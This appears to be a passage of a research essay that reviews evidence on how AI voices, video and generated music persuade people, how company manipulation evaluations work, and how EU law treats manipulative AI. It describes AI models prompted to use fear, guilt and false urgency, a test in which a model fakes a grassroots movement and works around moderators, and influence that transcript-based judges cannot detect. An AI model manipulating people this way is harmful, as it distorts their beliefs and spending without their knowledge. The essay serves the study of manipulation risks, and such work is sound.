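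The larger effect on belief may be rational. Footage of a senator saying something is better evidence that he said it than a typed account, or at least it was before anyone could generate such footage. All the clips in these experiments were genuine, and Wittenberg and colleagues leave open whether the results would hold for deepfakes. If they do, the main danger of a fake video may be that people believe in an event that never happened, rather than that the speaker's face and voice persuade them.

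An effect of 0.08 is small, but the transcripts also had little effect. Reading a transcript of an advertisement raised agreement by 0.07 compared with no message, so watching the video raised it by about 0.07 + 0.08 = 0.15, roughly twice as much. For the Covid-19 clips, whose transcripts had a larger effect than those of the advertisements, video increased the effect by about four fifths.

These estimates could be too high or too low. Few people would choose to read a transcript, and a well-written article might persuade better than one, which would shrink video's advantage. But the experiments made everyone pay attention. People scrolling through a feed may stop for a video and skip a paragraph, which would give video a larger advantage than it had in a survey. The researchers also measured opinions immediately afterwards, so the difference may fade.

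Video's advantage varied little from clip to clip. Even the largest estimated advantage on agreement was smaller than the smallest on belief. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to tune the non-verbal part of a political message. However, the statistical model pulled unusual clips toward the average, and nobody had made several versions of the same clip with different music or speakers, which a generator could easily do.

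### AI voices in political conversations

Before OpenAI released the voice mode of GPT-4o, a model it has since retired, outside testers got the voice mode to repeat false information aloud. Some of them worried that false claims would be more persuasive in speech than in writing, especially if the model spoke with emotion. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) reports a test of the voice's persuasiveness on more than 3,800 people in American states without a close Senate race. Participants heard a recorded clip or had a spoken conversation, with either the AI or a human as the speaker. The researchers measured the change in hypothetical party preferences immediately and a week later. The following results come from matching the chart's figures to the ratios in the text.

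| Speaker and format | Immediate effect (%) | One week later (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AI clip | 6.08 | −0.72 |
| Human clip | 7.82 | 1.19 |
| AI conversation | 5.74 | 0.82 |
| Human conversation | 8.85 | 1.78 |

The AI clips had 78 percent of the effect of the human clips, and the AI conversations had 65 percent of the effect of the human conversations. Most of the effect had disappeared a week later. The AI conversations kept about a seventh of their immediate effect and the human ones about a fifth. The slightly negative one-week figure for AI clips is probably noise, but the system card's discussion gives no margins of error.

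This test compares an AI speaker with a human speaker, so it doesn't measure what a voice adds to a text. The wording also varied, because two people talking won't say the same things as a person and a chatbot. OpenAI rated the model's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text, but these ratings can't show whether speech persuades less, because the text test asked about political issues instead of parties and compared the AI with professionally written articles. The model is also old.

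In a newer experiment with the same family of models, *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), people in Britain talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The researchers told the model which side to take, or gave it no side, but never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views instead. On an 11-point scale, the model moved people 0.96 points when it argued "not far enough" and 0.38 points when it argued "too far". With no assigned side, it still moved them 0.37 points toward "not far enough".

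The experiment included 616 people but had no group that read the replies. The researchers could have shown the same kind of reply on a screen, because the system wrote each one as text before speech software read it aloud. The experiment kept the voice roughly fixed and varied the words, so the difference between the two sides is more likely to come from what the model said. The model offered evidence in 98 percent of the "not far enough" conversations and 88 percent of the others, and it was much more likely to address the person's own reasons in the "not far enough" conversations.

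Frantzi and colleagues also found that nearly all the conversations were flattering. People who had flattering conversations enjoyed them more and found them more persuasive, but their opinions changed no more than other people's. The researchers didn't assign flattery at random, so this is only a correlation. Still, it resembles the result for the calm music, where liking and effectiveness also didn't match.

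*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) tested both typed debates (32 people) and spoken ones (24 people). In both formats, an AI persuaded people more than a neutral conversation did. With groups this small, a difference between speech and text would have to be about three quarters of a standard deviation to be detected reliably, which is at least six times the advantage video had in the transcript experiments. The spoken group also saw a transcript on the screen.

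### One synthetic voice in five styles

Varying the voice itself is a more direct way to study *prosody*, the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics*, generated female Mandarin voices in five styles: authoritative, overly friendly, emotional, urgent and hesitant. They chose each style for a commercial purpose. A hesitant voice, for instance, might make people doubt information a company wants them to ignore. In the main experiment, 36 people used the voices in a shopping setting and in a question-and-answer task where the voice promoted false information.

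When the voice sounded authoritative, the share of people choosing the promoted answer rose from 22.7 to 77.3 percent. In the shopping task, the share choosing the promoted option rose from 2.9 to 61.7 percent. The paper also reports the second change as a 2,027.6 percent increase, a figure that is so large mainly because the starting share was so small.

Chance can't plausibly explain gaps of more than 50 points, even with 36 people, but it is much less clear that a real shopping assistant could produce them. Someone who doesn't know the answer to a question, and has nothing to lose by guessing, may treat a confident tone as a hint. North and colleagues' wine shoppers were in a similar position. A person spending their own money on a product they know has better information than tone of voice. These figures also come from the most striking of several voices and settings, so a repeat experiment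 would probably find smaller gaps.

A confident tone also differs from background music because it normally carries information. People tend to sound sure when they are sure, and listeners sensibly rely on that, but a synthetic voice can sound equally certain about anything. By Noggle's account of manipulation, a company that uses such a voice to promote a false answer gives the listener a faulty belief, which makes the case easier to judge than supermarket music. Participants often didn't notice the manipulation, so the case also fits Susser and colleagues' account.

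Friendly and emotional voices tended to work best at moderate strength, and an exaggerated urgent voice could put people off. An authoritative voice sometimes kept working when exaggerated. People also preferred an authoritative voice when asking questions and more emotional voices when shopping. A system tuned on people's reactions could therefore have more to learn about voice than the political clips suggest. But Zhang and colleagues designed the voice styles in advance and did not adjust them to anyone's reactions. They also tested only female voices in a language where pitch distinguishes words, so an English or male voice might give different results.

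### Four weeks with a talking chatbot

A voice may affect how often people return to a chatbot more than what they believe after one conversation. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with an engaging one. The researchers, some of them from OpenAI, asked everyone to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks.

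The words differed between the groups. The instructions made the engaging voice more expressive in intonation and content, and the neutral voice more professional. The trial therefore compares three chatbot personalities, two of which could speak.

The last three columns of the table show how each voice group differed from the text group at the end. Negative numbers mean less loneliness, less emotional dependence on the chatbot and less *problematic use* (excessive or compulsive use).

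| Chatbot | Minutes a day | Loneliness | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4.35 | (baseline) | (baseline) | (baseline) |
| Neutral voice | 5.56 | −0.04 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice | 6.16 | −0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |

The voice groups look slightly better off. The differences are statistically significant but tiny in both scale points and standard deviations. The loneliness scale runs from 1 to 4, and participants' initial scores had a standard deviation of 0.77.

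The voices may not have had even this small benefit, because Fang and colleagues adjusted the last three columns for time spent with the chatbot. They found that people who used it longer ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. If the extra use caused any of that, then a voice that keeps people talking longer does harm that the adjustment removes from the comparison. They also took the starting scores for dependence and problematic use after the first week, so the comparison would miss any effect that had already appeared by then.

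It is also unclear whether longer use caused the worse outcomes, because the researchers assigned people to a voice but not to a number of minutes, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. For the same reason, it is unclear whether heavy use caused the neutral voice's advantages to fade. Heavy users of that voice socialized less and had more problematic use than heavy users of text. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether any version was better than none.

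The effect on time is better supported because it comes directly from the random assignment. People spent 28 percent longer with the neutral voice than with text, and 42 percent longer with the engaging one. Part of this may be because listening to an answer usually takes longer than reading it. But that doesn't as easily explain why people spent 36 seconds a day longer with the engaging voice than with the neutral one. A company that tuned a voice to increase time spent would have reason to make it more engaging, although the trial can't separate the effect of the warmer tone from that of the warmer words.

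There is less evidence on short-term feelings. In *Future You* (2025), people talked with an AI version of their older self by text, by voice or through an avatar. Hope rose in all three groups, with no significant differences between the formats in hope, emotional state or motivation. But the reported statistics imply only about 23 people each in the text and voice groups, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large difference.

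### What a text-only test would miss

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that most tests of AI persuasion, including theirs, use text. They cite the small advantage of political video over text as a reason not to expect voices and faces to make AI much more persuasive. They also cite an experiment in which skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive.

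How much persuasion a text test misses depends partly on whether video adds a fixed amount to the effect of the words or multiplies it. If opinions on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, video's advantage of 0.08 to 0.11 standard deviations is 2 to 3 points. In Hackenburg and colleagues' typed conversations, AI moved opinions by about 14 points. If a voice and face added 2 or 3 points to that, a text test would capture most of the total. If they nearly doubled the effect, as they did for the advertisements, it would miss almost half. The transcript experiments can't distinguish these possibilities, because all their messages had small effects.

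Speaking could make a chatbot less persuasive by slowing it down. The AI in those typed conversations wrote nearly 300 words per reply, which would take about two minutes to say aloud. When the researchers limited its replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than trained debaters. An experiment that uses the same words in speech and text excludes this disadvantage, but a real voice assistant would have it.

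In the best available evidence, video changes political opinions only slightly more than text does, and how much an AI voice adds is unknown. A test that used only text would miss more of the effect on whether people believe an event took place, or on how long they keep using a product. It might miss a very large effect on quick choices between unfamiliar options, but the only evidence for that is one small laboratory experiment.

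Very little is known about how a message's format affects lasting behavior. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention* tested advice on preventing obesity among Dutch adults. Both versions reduced the amount people ate compared with a control group, but only the video version also significantly lowered their body mass index. This favors video, though the two versions may still have had similar effects on body mass index. Studies of opinions are a poor substitute for trials that measure behavior. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between how far different AI conversations changed attitudes and how far they changed behavior. A voice that barely affects what people think of a charity might therefore still affect whether they donate.

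None of these experiments tuned a voice or face using people's reactions, so they can't show how much tuning would add. An experiment to measure what an ordinary AI voice adds would be fairly cheap to run. If it asked for opinions only at the end, it would need about 2,450 people in each group to reliably detect an advantage of 0.08 standard deviations. Asking beforehand as well removes most of the noise, because people's opinions are fairly stable. In Frantzi and colleagues' control group, opinions before and after had a correlation of 0.94. At that correlation, the new experiment would need about 290 people to read the replies and 290 to hear them, fewer in total than took part in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment. Conversations would make opinions less stable, so a careful researcher might double or triple the number.

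## Do current manipulation tests miss non-verbal influence?

Most tests of whether AI can persuade or manipulate people use typed conversation. One of the most thorough is Google DeepMind's study of its model Gemini 3 Pro, which Akbulut and colleagues published in March 2026. They ran nine experiments on public policy, finance and health with 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

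### What a standard test measures

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the experiment, they said how strongly they supported a policy, how they would divide an imaginary $1,000 between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. About a third then read cards that favored one side. The rest chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges, without knowing that it had a goal, such as turning them against the policy. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative techniques, and in the other they gave it only the goal and an instruction not to deceive anyone or invent facts.

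Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and made two decisions that seemed to have real consequences. One was a commitment in principle, such as agreeing to sign a petition or talk to a financial adviser. The other involved money, such as donating part of a $3 bonus.

*Efficacy* is how far people's beliefs or behavior change, which the researchers measured by comparing each chat group with the people who read cards. *Propensity* is how often the model uses manipulative techniques. The researchers measured it by having another language model read the chats about public policy and mark every reply that contained any of eight techniques: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning other groups, false promises, false urgency, pressure to conform, attempts to make people doubt their own perception, and attempts to make them doubt their surroundings.

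Gemini used at least one manipulative technique in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate, and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. But the extra manipulation usually didn't change more minds. The table shows where the results of the chats differed significantly from those of the cards.

| Domain | Belief grew stronger | Belief changed sides | Commitment in principle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
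| Public policy | Both versions did better | Both did better | Both did better | Not significant |
| Finance | Both did better, the manipulative version most | Both did better | Not significant | Both did better |
| Health | The goal-only version did worse | The manipulative version did better | Not significant | Not significant |

The chats affected behavior less consistently than beliefs, with significant gains on only two of the six behavioral measures. The results also depend on how persuasive the cards were. In the health experiments, the cards looked like reviews from a focus group and worked unusually well, so the chats had less to add.

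Emotional appeals didn't seem to make the model more persuasive. People were less likely to change their minds or act when it had appealed to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their minds when it had maligned other groups or made them doubt their surroundings. These correlations are weak evidence, because the model may have appealed to fear after someone resisted, and the researchers didn't adjust for the number of comparisons.

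The study covers only text. Akbulut and colleagues leave audio, video, and subliminal and highly personalized techniques to future research. They also tested the model only as the manipulator, not as a tool for making manipulative content. A campaign that used a generator to make frightening posters would fall outside the study for both reasons. So would the pulse-tuned shopping app, which never converses with its customers.

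### Influence that leaves no transcript

A judge that reads only transcripts has to give the same score to any two performances of the same words. In Hadi and Valenzuela's step-counting experiment, for example, people who received encouraging texts walked more when the phone vibrated, which a judge could not explain from the texts alone. The judge also could not tell whether a synthetic voice read a script hesitantly or with authority.

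Some models can now process audio and images, so a model acting as a judge doesn't have to rely on a transcript. It would still need criteria for what counts as manipulation. A sentence like "Everyone on your street has already signed" is recognizable as pressure to conform in almost any conversation. Low strings are not manipulative in themselves, so a judge would also need information about the music's purpose and what listeners knew about it. Detection is harder when a generator is tuned on sales, because tuning may produce a mix of tempo and timbre that nobody has ever described and that is missing from the judge's list of techniques.

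Even for text, a manipulation score depends heavily on which techniques the test counts. In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated people asking five language models for everyday information and advice, and had another model label the replies using a list of 40 persuasion techniques. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one technique, and the most common, an appeal to logic, appeared in 68.9 percent. A list that broad flags almost everything, including good arguments, while Google DeepMind's list of eight techniques flagged fewer than one reply in ten when the model was given only a goal. Anyone who drew up a list for music would have to decide whether to include a rising tempo, and the main accounts of manipulation disagree about that.

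*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) measured whether models attempt to persuade people on harmful topics, rather than whether they succeed. In text, an attempt is usually visible, because the model either writes the argument or refuses. But if a music generator slows the tempo, an observer would not recognize that as an attempt to persuade.

### Opinions, information and action

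Efficacy measures avoid these problems because they record what happened to people, whatever caused it. But most text experiments have recorded only stated opinions. These seem to respond mainly to information, and wordless background music provides very little.

The best evidence comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In its experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models. Models told to supply facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Some strategies based on psychology did worse than the simple instruction, including moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values.

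Hackenburg and colleagues also used people's reactions to optimize replies. They trained a surrogate model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. This increased the opinion shift by 2.3 points for openly available models, but only by about 0.6 for models that companies had already trained extensively.

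For the open models, this selection also added 1.15 checkable claims per conversation. Comparing strategies, the researchers found that each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion, so the added claims would explain only about 0.35 of the 2.3-point gain. This rough calculation suggests that most of the gain came from something other than the number of claims, such as their relevance or the tone of the reply. Even in text, selecting for whatever works may introduce influences that researchers aren't counting.

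Changing what people do seems to work differently from changing what they think. In the two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked with an AI about a real petition, which they could then sign with their name and email address. The persuasive conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. Telling the AI to supply information about the issue nearly tripled its effect on support for the petition in the first experiment (0.20 against 0.07 in standardized units), but made almost no difference to signing. In the second experiment, the same instruction was the least effective of eight strategies at getting signatures. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with changes in support (r = 0.87 in the first experiment) but not with signing (r = −0.15).

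Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, effects on support and effects on signing had a correlation of only 0.05. Across the eight strategies in the second, it was 0.18. The two effects could still be related, because with so few points the 95 percent intervals are wide, from about −0.47 to 0.55 and from −0.60 to 0.79. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which left little variation to predict. Still, a researcher who chose a strategy by its effect on opinions would have chosen a poor one for collecting signatures.

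The effects also differed by group, with opinions changing mostly among people who hadn't supported the petition and signing rising mostly among those who already did. Someone who already agrees needs only a push to act, which a mood could plausibly provide. Similarly, a customer who likes a jacket might buy it because the music excites them, yet rate it the same as before. An attitude test would miss that influence. It could also overstate the influence on purchases if a good mood raised the rating but the customer bought nothing.

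That is a reason to distrust attitude scores, but it doesn't show that mood strongly influences action. Of the eight strategies, one that tried to stir people's emotions raised signing by between 16.2 and 20.6 points, while helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2. Some kinds of information can also lead to action. In their later contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI explain what donations to a children's charity achieve. People then gave about 21 pence more of a £1 bonus than people who had discussed a neutral topic. Professional fundraisers raised giving by about 7 pence.

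### One conversation at a time

A typical test measures the effect of a single conversation, and that effect can be large at first but fades. In the 2025 political experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the contest with human persuaders, the AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues recommend testing whether repeated conversations sustain or add to the effects.

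Background music would probably have a much smaller effect each time, but people may hear it every day. If tuned music raised the share of visits that end in a purchase from 2.0 to 2.1 percent, an app with ten million visits a day would gain 10,000 sales a day. An experiment would need more than 300,000 visits with each kind of music to detect that difference reliably. Akbulut and colleagues had about 1,100 people per group in each domain, which is enough to reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points in a choice that half of people make.

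A single session would also test a closed loop at its weakest. On a customer's first visit, the app has no record of how that customer reacts, so it can only play what worked on other people. If personal tuning adds anything, the effect should grow over later visits, which the experiment would not measure.

### What the companies' frameworks cover

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which severe dangers they assess and how. OpenAI's framework still included persuasion when the company tested GPT-4o's voice. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) narrowed the framework's focus and dropped the category in April 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* quotes the company's explanation that persuasion doesn't fit its criteria for severe harm and often needs society-level solutions. Mowshowitz was not convinced, but an AI safety researcher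 who spoke anonymously to Fortune (2025) thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release.

OpenAI again addresses manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules. The framework describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", such as influence operations and election interference. It grades models by tier for cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, and loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks monitoring models after release may work better than testing them beforehand.

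There is some case for monitoring non-verbal influence after deployment. A music generator doesn't affect a customer's pulse until a company connects it to a smartwatch and a sales target, and the developer can't test that combination in advance. But monitoring limited to text would miss the music, just as a judge given only transcripts would.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) sets a threshold for manipulation, which it labels exploratory. A model reaches the threshold if its interactions with people can substantially and systematically change their beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, in a way likely to cause additional severe harm. The definition doesn't specify a medium, so a talking assistant could meet it. But it may not cover a generated poster, because people who see the poster don't interact with the model. Read literally, "beliefs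 and behavior" would also exclude music that changes what people buy without changing what they think.

Google DeepMind also considers the kinds of input and output a model handles (its modality) when deciding whether a new version has changed enough to need a fresh assessment. In principle, adding a voice could therefore count toward retesting. The study by Akbulut and colleagues, which expands on results the company first released with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, shows what such a test has looked like so far.

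Anthropic tests whether a model can run an influence campaign by itself. The test first appeared in April in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a summary of the test. The model gets simulated social media tools and has to work around moderators and opponents. In one scenario, it tries to discourage people from voting by faking a grassroots movement.

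In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that a version of the model without safeguards scored in the range linked to the company's Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test has become too easy to reveal differences between strong models and its targets are simulated. Simulated targets are a particular weakness in testing non-verbal influence, because a program playing a voter has no bodily reactions and can't show whether a picture or a tune would affect a person emotionally.

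According to the same card, Claude outputs only text, but a text model can direct other generators, as in JD.com's advertising system and MindMelody. Testing the text model's own conversations would reveal little about what it could do in such a system.

### Untested, or shown to escape?

A company with a limited testing budget could reasonably test typed conversation first. Typed conversations with AI have changed political opinions far more than video has increased the effect of a message's words. The evidence that music affects online shopping is weak, and the very large effect of an authoritative synthetic voice comes from one small experiment. In the contest between human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness between 13 groups.

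Behavioral outcomes can also measure influence through any channel. A signature on a petition counts the same whether words, a voice or a piece of music prompted it. Google DeepMind could keep its petitions and bonuses and add a group that hears the replies aloud, without needing a theory of how voices manipulate people or a list of suspicious intonations.

However, the small effects in text experiments are weaker evidence than they seem, because participants are paid to engage. Conversations in the contest with human persuaders lasted a median of 14 minutes, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such long exchanges would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* suggests that getting people to engage at all may be the main obstacle to changing their behavior with AI. Voices, faces and music may matter most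 for getting that engagement. In the four-week chatbot trial, for instance, people spent longer with the engaging voice than with text. Experiments that fix how long people listen can't measure influence that comes from holding their attention longer.

Scoring a transcript can't detect non-verbal influence, but measuring outcomes may. A simple step count revealed the effect of the vibrating phones. Researchers have mostly not applied the outcome part of the standard test to generated music, pictures and voices.

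No experiment on generated stimuli has shown that an outcome test misses a harmful effect. To show this, researchers would have to find no effect in an experiment like Google DeepMind's and then find that the same stimulus harms real users. Outcome tests would most likely miss effects too small to detect in a few thousand volunteers, and effects that appear only after a system has spent weeks adapting to one person.

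## What does the law already forbid?

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, prohibits some uses of AI. Companies must comply with these prohibitions, whereas OpenAI was free to drop persuasion from its own safety framework. The prohibition most relevant to emotional stimuli is Article 5(1)(a), on harmful manipulation, which has applied since 2 February 2025.

### Four conditions

A practice breaks Article 5(1)(a) only if it meets four conditions at once. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set them out:

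1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behavior. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behavior causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

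A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the behavior and the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, treats this link as a fifth condition. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on how to interpret the ban.

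The original proposal was even narrower. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, it covered only subliminal techniques until the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive techniques, financial harm, and unintended effects. The original version would have allowed music that customers could plainly hear, however much money it cost them.

### Stimuli that people don't notice or can't resist

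The Act doesn't define subliminal techniques, but the Commission describes them as working outside conscious awareness. Its examples include pictures flashed too briefly to notice during a video, speech masked by other sounds, and physical sensations too faint to notice. Using such a technique is illegal only if the Act's other conditions are also met. That may be rare, because subliminal stimuli have had only modest effects in experiments.

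The Commission also gives a much broader description, under which a technique can be subliminal if people are unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effect on their decisions. This would cover slow music in a shop if shoppers hear it but don't know that it slows them down. The wording is close to a definition that Juan Pablo Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in 2023, because they thought a ban on imperceptible stimuli would miss too much. But *Recital 29*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes subliminal stimuli as ones that people cannot perceive. A court would have to decide which reading is right.

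For audible music the choice may not matter, because a *purposefully manipulative* technique doesn't have to be hidden. One of the Commission's examples is "sensory manipulation", in which an AI system uses background audio or images to alter people's moods. The system might make users more anxious and so influence their behavior to the point of significant harm. This is very close to emotional optimization without words. But because the harm is part of the example, it doesn't settle whether music that merely puts customers in a buying mood is manipulative.

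In another example, closer to the pulse-tuned shopping app, a system secretly infers consumers' emotions and offers them higher-priced products when they are most likely to buy. The Commission calls this manipulation, but it would still have to cause significant harm to break Article 5(1)(a).

*Recital 29* extends the ban to techniques that people notice but can't control or resist. Under the law, as in Klenk's account, manipulation therefore doesn't have to be hidden, and a company couldn't make the shopping app legal just by announcing that its music adapts to the customer's pulse. But openness and consent count in a company's favor. The Commission says that a language course using subliminal techniques isn't manipulative if people understand what it does and freely choose it. Lawful medical treatment is also exempt, which protects the music therapist.

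A generator tuned on sales might learn to exploit anxiety without anyone at the company intending it. The Commission thinks the ban still applies, because Article 5 concerns what the AI system does, and it cites Carroll and colleagues on how systems can learn manipulation from their training data. It makes an exception for manipulation that is "merely incidental", if the company has taken suitable precautions. A company that trains its generator to increase customers' spending would find it hard to argue that the resulting manipulation was incidental.

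A court might reject the Commission's interpretation. The word "purposefully" normally implies that someone has a purpose, and *Recital 29* says only that a company need not intend to cause significant harm. The Commission replies that an AI system can pursue an implicit objective of its own. In a tuned generator, that objective is the reward signal.

### Does the ban cover scent?

The Commission's description of subliminal stimuli mentions sound, sight and touch but not smell. *Recital 29* mentions only audio, images and video.

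Scent is probably covered anyway. Article 5(1)(a) doesn't mention any medium, and a scent can be too faint to notice, or noticeable and hard to resist. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital can't override the law's articles, and this one introduces its list with "such as". The Commission added touch, so it evidently doesn't regard the list as complete. Interpreting the ban narrowly, as the Commission advises, doesn't require an exception for scent that the text doesn't contain, though a company could argue otherwise.

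It is less clear whether the law applies when AI designs a scent but doesn't deliver it. If software in a casino adjusts the scent in the air according to how long people keep gambling, an AI system is using the technique on them. But if a company uses AI to design a perfume and sells it in bottles, the AI is finished before any customer smells the perfume, and the bottle isn't an AI system. An AI-generated song on a CD raises the same problem.

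### Shop music and a gambling app

Suppose a supermarket tunes AI-generated background music to increase sales, and the average bill rises from €50.00 to €51.50. Suppose also that a gambling app infers from a user's pulse and growing bets that they are distressed, and adjusts its sound to keep them playing. The user loses €6,000 in a month, including their rent money.

| Condition | Supermarket music | Gambling sounds |
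|---|---|---|
| AI system in use | Met | Met |
| Manipulative technique | Arguable, since shoppers don't know the music's purpose | Probably met, since the sound exploits distress |
| Material distortion of behavior | Doubtful, since the influence is small | Likely, if the sound keeps the user playing |
| Significant harm | Not met for a typical shopper | Met, if the sound caused much of the loss |

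Significant harm can be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission suggests considering how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and whether it accumulates. Someone who visits the supermarket every week would spend €78 more a year and get extra groceries for the money. A million such shoppers would spend an extra €78 million, but the Commission also requires the effect on each individual to be material and significant. The supermarket's music would therefore be legal under Article 5(1)(a) even if authorities decided it was manipulative.

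However, the average could hide serious harm. Spending would also rise 3 percent if 99 shoppers in 100 spent the same as before and one compulsive buyer spent four times as much, an extra €7,800 a year. Authorities normally consider the average member of the affected group, but the Commission lets them consider particular individuals when manipulation is highly personalized or harms specific vulnerable groups. If they did so here, the music might be illegal.

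In the gambling case, the loss is serious, but the sound may not have caused it. The tuning did little damage if the user would have lost €5,900 with ordinary sound, but it doubled the loss if they would have lost €3,000. Authorities don't have to prove exactly what would have happened, but they need enough evidence that the effect is likely, based on scientific knowledge and the system's observed effects on people. They should also ask whether the company could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it. If the company compared tuned sound with ordinary sound, its records might show both whether the tuning was likely to increase losses and whether the company could have foreseen this.

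A separate ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It also requires significant harm, but doesn't require the system to impair anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission thinks the ban may protect people who are temporarily unemployed or deeply in debt. Loneliness alone doesn't count as such a vulnerability, because anyone can be lonely, but exploiting it could still break Article 5(1)(a).

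The harm condition also keeps many ordinary products legal. In another of the Commission's examples, a music platform infers users' emotions and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The Commission considers significant harm unlikely because users are just listening to music. The shopping app tuned to users' pulses would probably be legal too, unless customers spent far more than they could afford.

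### Too narrow or too vague?

Critics who find the ban too narrow object mainly to the harm condition. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius complained in 2021 that the original proposal could allow a manipulative system as long as it was unlikely to harm an individual. Anyone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself will have the same complaint about the final text. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that automated profiling for political targeting could significantly affect citizens without causing them significant harm. A campaign that tuned frightening images to win votes might therefore escape the ban.

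Others find the ban too vague. The Act doesn't define subliminal techniques, manipulative techniques or significant harm, and the Commission says each case needs its own assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum considers some criteria highly subjective, such as whether a technique influences how people form values and opinions. A game designer who wants tense music can't easily tell in advance whether it would count as manipulative.

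Both criticisms have merit, but they apply to different products. Vague definitions matter little for supermarket music, because the harm is too small for the ban to apply. They matter more for games and gambling, where a few users may suffer serious losses and a designer could face a very large fine. A list of forbidden sounds and images would be clearer than the definitions, but a tuned generator could find effective stimuli that weren't on it. The harm condition is easier to defend if other laws cover less harmful manipulation.

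### Advertising, consumer and transparency rules

The EU bans subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising whether or not they cause harm. *Prohibited AI practices* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) traces the ban to Article 9 of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which covers television and streaming. An advertiser who flashes a brand name too quickly for viewers to see breaks this rule even if nobody buys anything. But a soundtrack that viewers can hear isn't subliminal in the usual sense, so the rule doesn't cover most emotional advertising.

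The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is more useful because it covers all traders who target EU consumers, whether or not they use AI, and doesn't require significant harm. Authorities need only show that an unfair practice is likely to make an average consumer take a commercial decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken. In law, the average consumer is reasonably well informed and observant, but in the 2024 *Compass Banca* case the Court of Justice accepted that cognitive biases can impair even this consumer's decisions.

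However, a practice that influences a decision is unfair only if it is also misleading, aggressive or contrary to the standards of care expected of a professional trader. Ordinary shop music is probably none of these. The gambling app might be unfair, because knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair someone's judgment can count as aggressive.

Transparency rules under Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that companies using emotion recognition must tell people exposed to the system that it is operating. It is not clear that companies must also say that the system's purpose is to increase spending.

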